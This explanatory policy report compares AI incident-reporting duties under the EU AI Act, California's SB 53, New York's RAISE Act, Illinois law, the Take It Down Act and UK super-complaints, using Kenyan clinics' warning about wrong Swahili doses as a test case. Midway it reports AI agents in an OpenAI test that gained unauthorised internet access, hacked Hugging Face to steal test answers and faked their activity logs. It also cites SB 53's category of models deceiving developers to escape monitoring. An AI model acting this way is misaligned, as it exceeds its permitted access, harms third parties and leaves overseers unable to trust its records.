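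The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. But the duty to report begins only once somebody has suffered serious harm. If a hospital caught a hundred wrong doses recommended by an AI system before any patient took them, Article 73 would not require a report.

Article 73 does not yet apply to any AI system in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July, and Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the duties that depend on them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the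 authorities they need to enforce the rules.

Once the rules apply, a provider without a reporting procedure can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The July changes also made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That would include ChatGPT and Gemini. But a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because patients ask it about medicines, since the category depends largely on the purpose the provider gives the product.

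### Article 55 and the code of practice

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report relevant information and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

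A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for Article 55's requirement to report without "undue delay". Signatories commit to sending a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 applies to all five companies if their models qualify, whether or not they signed the code.

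The code suggests that signatories look for incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and that they tell users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels. It also lists anonymous channels and incident forms as possible ways to monitor a model after release. These measures are optional, and the code doesn't require a company to confirm that it received a safety report or to explain what it decided.

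The code's copyright chapter is stricter. Signatories must name a contact for rightsholders, let them complain electronically, and handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. A novelist who believes a developer has ignored her copyright therefore has a stronger assurance that her complaint will be handled than a midwife who has found a dangerous dose. The difference is probably because rightsholders are organised and can sue. The chapter also shows that developers can accept a duty to handle outside complaints.

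### Complaints and alerts to EU authorities

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act sets no deadline for a decision and gives the complainant no right to a particular outcome. The complaint must allege a breach as well as a harm, so if the clinics reported that a chatbot gives wrong doses in Swahili, they would also have to identify the rule that the developer had broken.

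Article 89 lets companies that build products on another firm's model complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. Clinics whose patients use such a product cannot complain under that article, although the clinics may be the first to notice a fault.

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. Local groups cannot issue an alert themselves. They could send evidence to a panel member, but like the activists in Myanmar, they would then depend on knowing the right person.

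### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

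Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

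A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. CalMatters (2025) reports that harms such as disinformation fall outside the law.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal that accepts reports from developers and the public. Senders must explain why the incident qualifies. The office "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public, so it is not legally required to read any public report.

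SB 53 also requires each developer to publish a way for people to contact it and a list of the languages its model supports. Both could help a local group. If a group reports a fault in Swahili, for example, a developer that lists Swahili can hardly claim it never intended the model to be used in that language. But the law doesn't require the developer to reply to these messages. Only employees who work on critical safety risks have a right to a response. If one of them reports a danger through a large developer's internal process, the company must send monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done.

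A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, enforcement depends more on outside warnings than the law's wording suggests.

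In an early complaint, a watchdog alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a new model; OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A harder case for the reporting rule came that summer, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI test gained unauthorised internet access and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, and agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

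A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The faked logs look like deception of the developer, so the decision may have depended on whether they showed a greater catastrophic risk. The attorney general has opened his own investigation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

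According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. The public will not be able to tell from these totals alone whether a particular warning led to anything.

### New York and Illinois from January 2027

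New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. Like California's law, it shortens the deadline to 24 hours when danger is imminent. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

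Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't gain time by postponing its formal conclusion. Detailed evidence of a qualifying incident from an outside group could start the period. Like California's office, New York's must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public.

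The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, so a family or clinic would have to persuade the attorney general to take action. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which probably includes every major chatbot.

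Illinois became the third state with such a law in summer 2026. Its limits are also 72 and 24 hours, according to Capitol News Illinois. Its disclosure requirement begins in January 2027, and audits follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. That simplifies compliance for developers, but it also extends the same gaps across the country.

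### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025, covers non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host user content have had to provide a way to request removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, the platform must take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule, and penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

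The person in the image can make the request or authorise someone else, such as a helpline, to make it. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that it was published without consent. The text does not limit requests to people in the United States, but a woman in Nairobi whose request gets no answer would need an American regulator to take up her case.

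This takedown law comes closest to making a company act directly on a warning, because it requires a specific action within a fixed time. It would require X to remove a sexualised image that Grok had posted, but it would not require xAI to stop Grok from making another. The EU's ban on nudification tools addresses the making of such images. The takedown law also doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how often they meet the deadline, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it works.

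The two-day deadline also creates a risk of wrongful removal, because a platform that is penalized only for leaving an image up will tend to delete lawful material when in doubt. The Act protects platforms from liability for removals made in good faith but gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. Someone could use a false request to silence a journalist or a sex educator.

### Super-complaints to Ofcom

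Britain's Online Safety Act lets eligible organisations bring a "super-complaint" to Ofcom about features of online services or the conduct of the companies that run them. Eligible organisations must be independent of those companies, have relevant expertise and represent users or the public. The problem must cause, or seriously risk, significant harm to people in the UK or damage to their freedom of expression. A complaint about a single service must also be particularly important or affect a particularly large number of people.

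Ofcom then has about four months to decide whether the complaint qualifies and to respond. The company has no deadline and faces no penalty unless Ofcom later finds that it broke the law. The route opened at the end of 2025, so there is little evidence yet of what it can achieve online.

Super-complaints have a longer record in British consumer markets. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which lenders were selling to borrowers who often did not need it or could never claim on it. The complaint led to a competition inquiry and, years later, a ban on selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. Such a slow process suits persistent faults better than emergencies. Ofcom's limited powers over private chatbot answers also restrict the use of super-complaints against AI developers.

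### The Swahili warning under each law

The table compares the Kenyan clinics' warning, sent before any child took a wrong dose, with two worse cases. In the last column, the death occurs in the EU, the United States or the UK, depending on the law.

| Law | Wrong doses, nobody hurt | A child dies in Kenya | A child dies where the law was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No duty | No duty | Report within ten days, if the system is high-risk and the postponed rules apply |
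| EU, Article 55 | No duty to report | Arguable | Report, if the model is among the most capable |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Take It Down Act | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| UK super-complaint | No duty | No duty | Ofcom must respond if an eligible body shows a wider problem on a service it regulates |

None of these laws requires the developer to answer the clinics' warning, whether the clinics send it to the contact address that SB 53 mandates, file it in California's portal or complain to an EU authority. Their forecast about the text-message service would not even trigger the reporting duties, which begin with an incident.

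The American state laws do not cover harm from a wrong dose, wherever the death occurs. Even 51 deaths would probably not qualify, because they would come from many separate conversations instead of a single incident and would not involve a weapon, cyberattack or escape from control. The listed crimes include murder and assault but not manslaughter, the most likely charge against a person who carelessly gave a fatal dose.

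Location matters far more in Europe. Under Article 73, companies report an incident to the country where it occurred, which implies that it occurred in the EU. Super-complaints concern harm to people in the UK. If a Swahili-speaking mother in Brussels got the same answer and her baby died, the developer of one of the most capable models would probably have to tell the AI Office under Article 55, even though the wording, the model and the mistake were the same as in Kenya.

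Article 55 is the most likely exception to this geographical limit. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, and Article 55 doesn't explicitly require these to occur in Europe. The clinics could therefore argue that a death in Kenya is reportable if the same model is on sale in the EU. A developer could answer that the Act exists to protect people in the EU and defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. Both readings are reasonable, and a court may have to choose between them.

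The clinics' findings could still matter after a death in Brussels, because they would show that the developer already had evidence of the fault. That would make it harder to deny a link between the chatbot and the death. Groups outside Europe therefore have a reason to send a dated copy of their evidence to a European partner or regulator, even when nobody there has to respond. This is hardly fair to the Kenyan patients, because their near misses would gain legal weight only after a child died elsewhere.

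Governments in other regions could write their own rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) predicts that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. A Kenyan law could require reports about Kenyan patients and let clinics file in Swahili. It would be hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in Kenya, although the Kenyan High Court's decision to hear the case against Meta suggests that being based abroad does not by itself exempt a company from Kenyan jurisdiction.

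### Deadlines and published figures

Lawmakers could fill the gaps in these laws by requiring developers to acknowledge every warning within a day or two and decide on serious ones within a fixed period. They could also require developers to publish how they respond, fund local partners and allow appeals to an independent body.

Political attention in California is on larger dangers. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans amid alarm over rogue AI incidents (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make, so the state can still decide how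 its office should treat reports from the public.

A company can send receipts automatically, but it needs people to decide on reports, so deadlines for decisions can be expensive. In the earlier example, a company received 50,200 reports a week and each took ten minutes to review. Deciding all of them on time would take about 209 full-time reviewers instead of 20. If the deadline covered only the 200 partner reports and the 5,000 public reports picked out by a quick first sort, 22 reviewers would be enough. A tiered deadline is therefore affordable, provided that someone checks the reports the first sort leaves out.

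A legal right to a decision could also attract many junk reports, as curl's programme of paying for reports did. A company could treat near-identical reports as one case and suspend senders who repeatedly invent faults. It should be more reluctant to require more information before the deadline begins, because the nurse may not know which model she used. Not paying for reports removes one motive for sending junk but does not stop an organised campaign.

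Companies can meet a deadline without reviewing reports properly. Facebook may have done this in Myanmar, where many of its replies arrived within minutes of the 48-hour mark. An outside auditor could discourage this by rereading a sample of closed reports. If 20 of 200 sampled Swahili reports had been wrongly rejected, the true share of wrong rejections would probably be between about 7% and 15%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. Rereading 200 reports at ten minutes each would take one reviewer less than a week.

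Published figures would make such gaming easier to see. A median is not enough, as Meta's response times showed, so companies could also publish the time within which they decide 90% of cases, the share of cases that never get a decision, and the number of warnings that led to a change, with separate figures for each major language. For languages with few reports, they could combine several years of data to avoid exposing the people who sent the reports.

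A company that reads a warning takes on legal risk because it can no longer say it did not know of the danger. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge rely heavily on what its staff knew. Voluntary intake can therefore put companies that accept warnings at a disadvantage. A duty that applies to all companies reduces this problem because a competitor that refused to accept warnings would be breaking the law. Companies may ask for protection from lawsuits in return. Protecting those that handle a warning promptly and well might be reasonable, but protecting any company that merely acknowledges one would remove much of the pressure to fix the product.

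### Paying local partners

Faster decisions would help few communities if local groups couldn't afford to collect the evidence. The French helpline 3018 needs 60 to 75 minutes per report, so one full-time worker at that pace could prepare roughly 1,400 to 1,800 reports a year. If a hundred partners each employed one worker, at a total cost of $40,000 per worker, the annual bill would be $4 million. That is 0.8% of $500 million, the revenue at which California counts a developer as large, and several developers could share the bill. Testing, translation and security would add to the cost.

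Critics fear that a funded NGO will soften its criticism to keep its grant, or produce reports to meet a target. This is a real risk, particularly if the developer chooses whom to pay and can stop at any time. Common Sense Media's harsh verdict on ChatGPT for Teens shows that company funding does not always soften criticism, but the group is a large American organisation with other sources of income, whereas a helpline in Kampala or Yangon might have only one funder.

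The RAISE Act requires large developers to share the cost of the New York office that supervises them. A similar levy could pay for local partners through an independent fund, so that no developer would decide which of its critics received money. Multi-year grants that pay for staff time rather than per report would weaken the incentive to please the funder or inflate the number of reports.

Government funding can disappear suddenly, as it did when most USAID programmes ended. It can also expose partners, as the later publication of the agency's files showed. A fund would have to keep some recipients' names confidential while letting auditors confirm that they exist and do the work. In countries where the state controls NGOs, it would also have to avoid giving money to groups that report the government's opponents.

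### An appeal outside the company

Without an independent appeal, the developer judges complaints about itself. An appeal body could have the power to reopen a closed report, require the company to explain its decision and order a repeat of the test. A small example is the expert panel at DEF CON that settled disputes over statistical reports of AI flaws. In the Kenyan clinics' case, two Swahili-speaking pharmacists could repeat the test by asking the chatbot the same forty questions and counting the dangerous answers.

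Developers can object that outsiders don't understand their systems and might order a repair that causes new faults. This is a good reason to have the appeal body decide only whether a fault exists and how serious it is. The company would then choose the remedy and have to prove that it works. The body could also take only cases of serious harm or repeated patterns, since it could never reconsider every rejected report.

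An appeal might take too long when people are in immediate danger, so the body would need the power to request a temporary measure, such as a warning beside infant doses, while it considers the case. It would also need to accept complaints from people outside the jurisdiction that created it. If only residents of California or the EU could appeal, a developer could still reject the clinics' warning without anyone else reviewing its decision.
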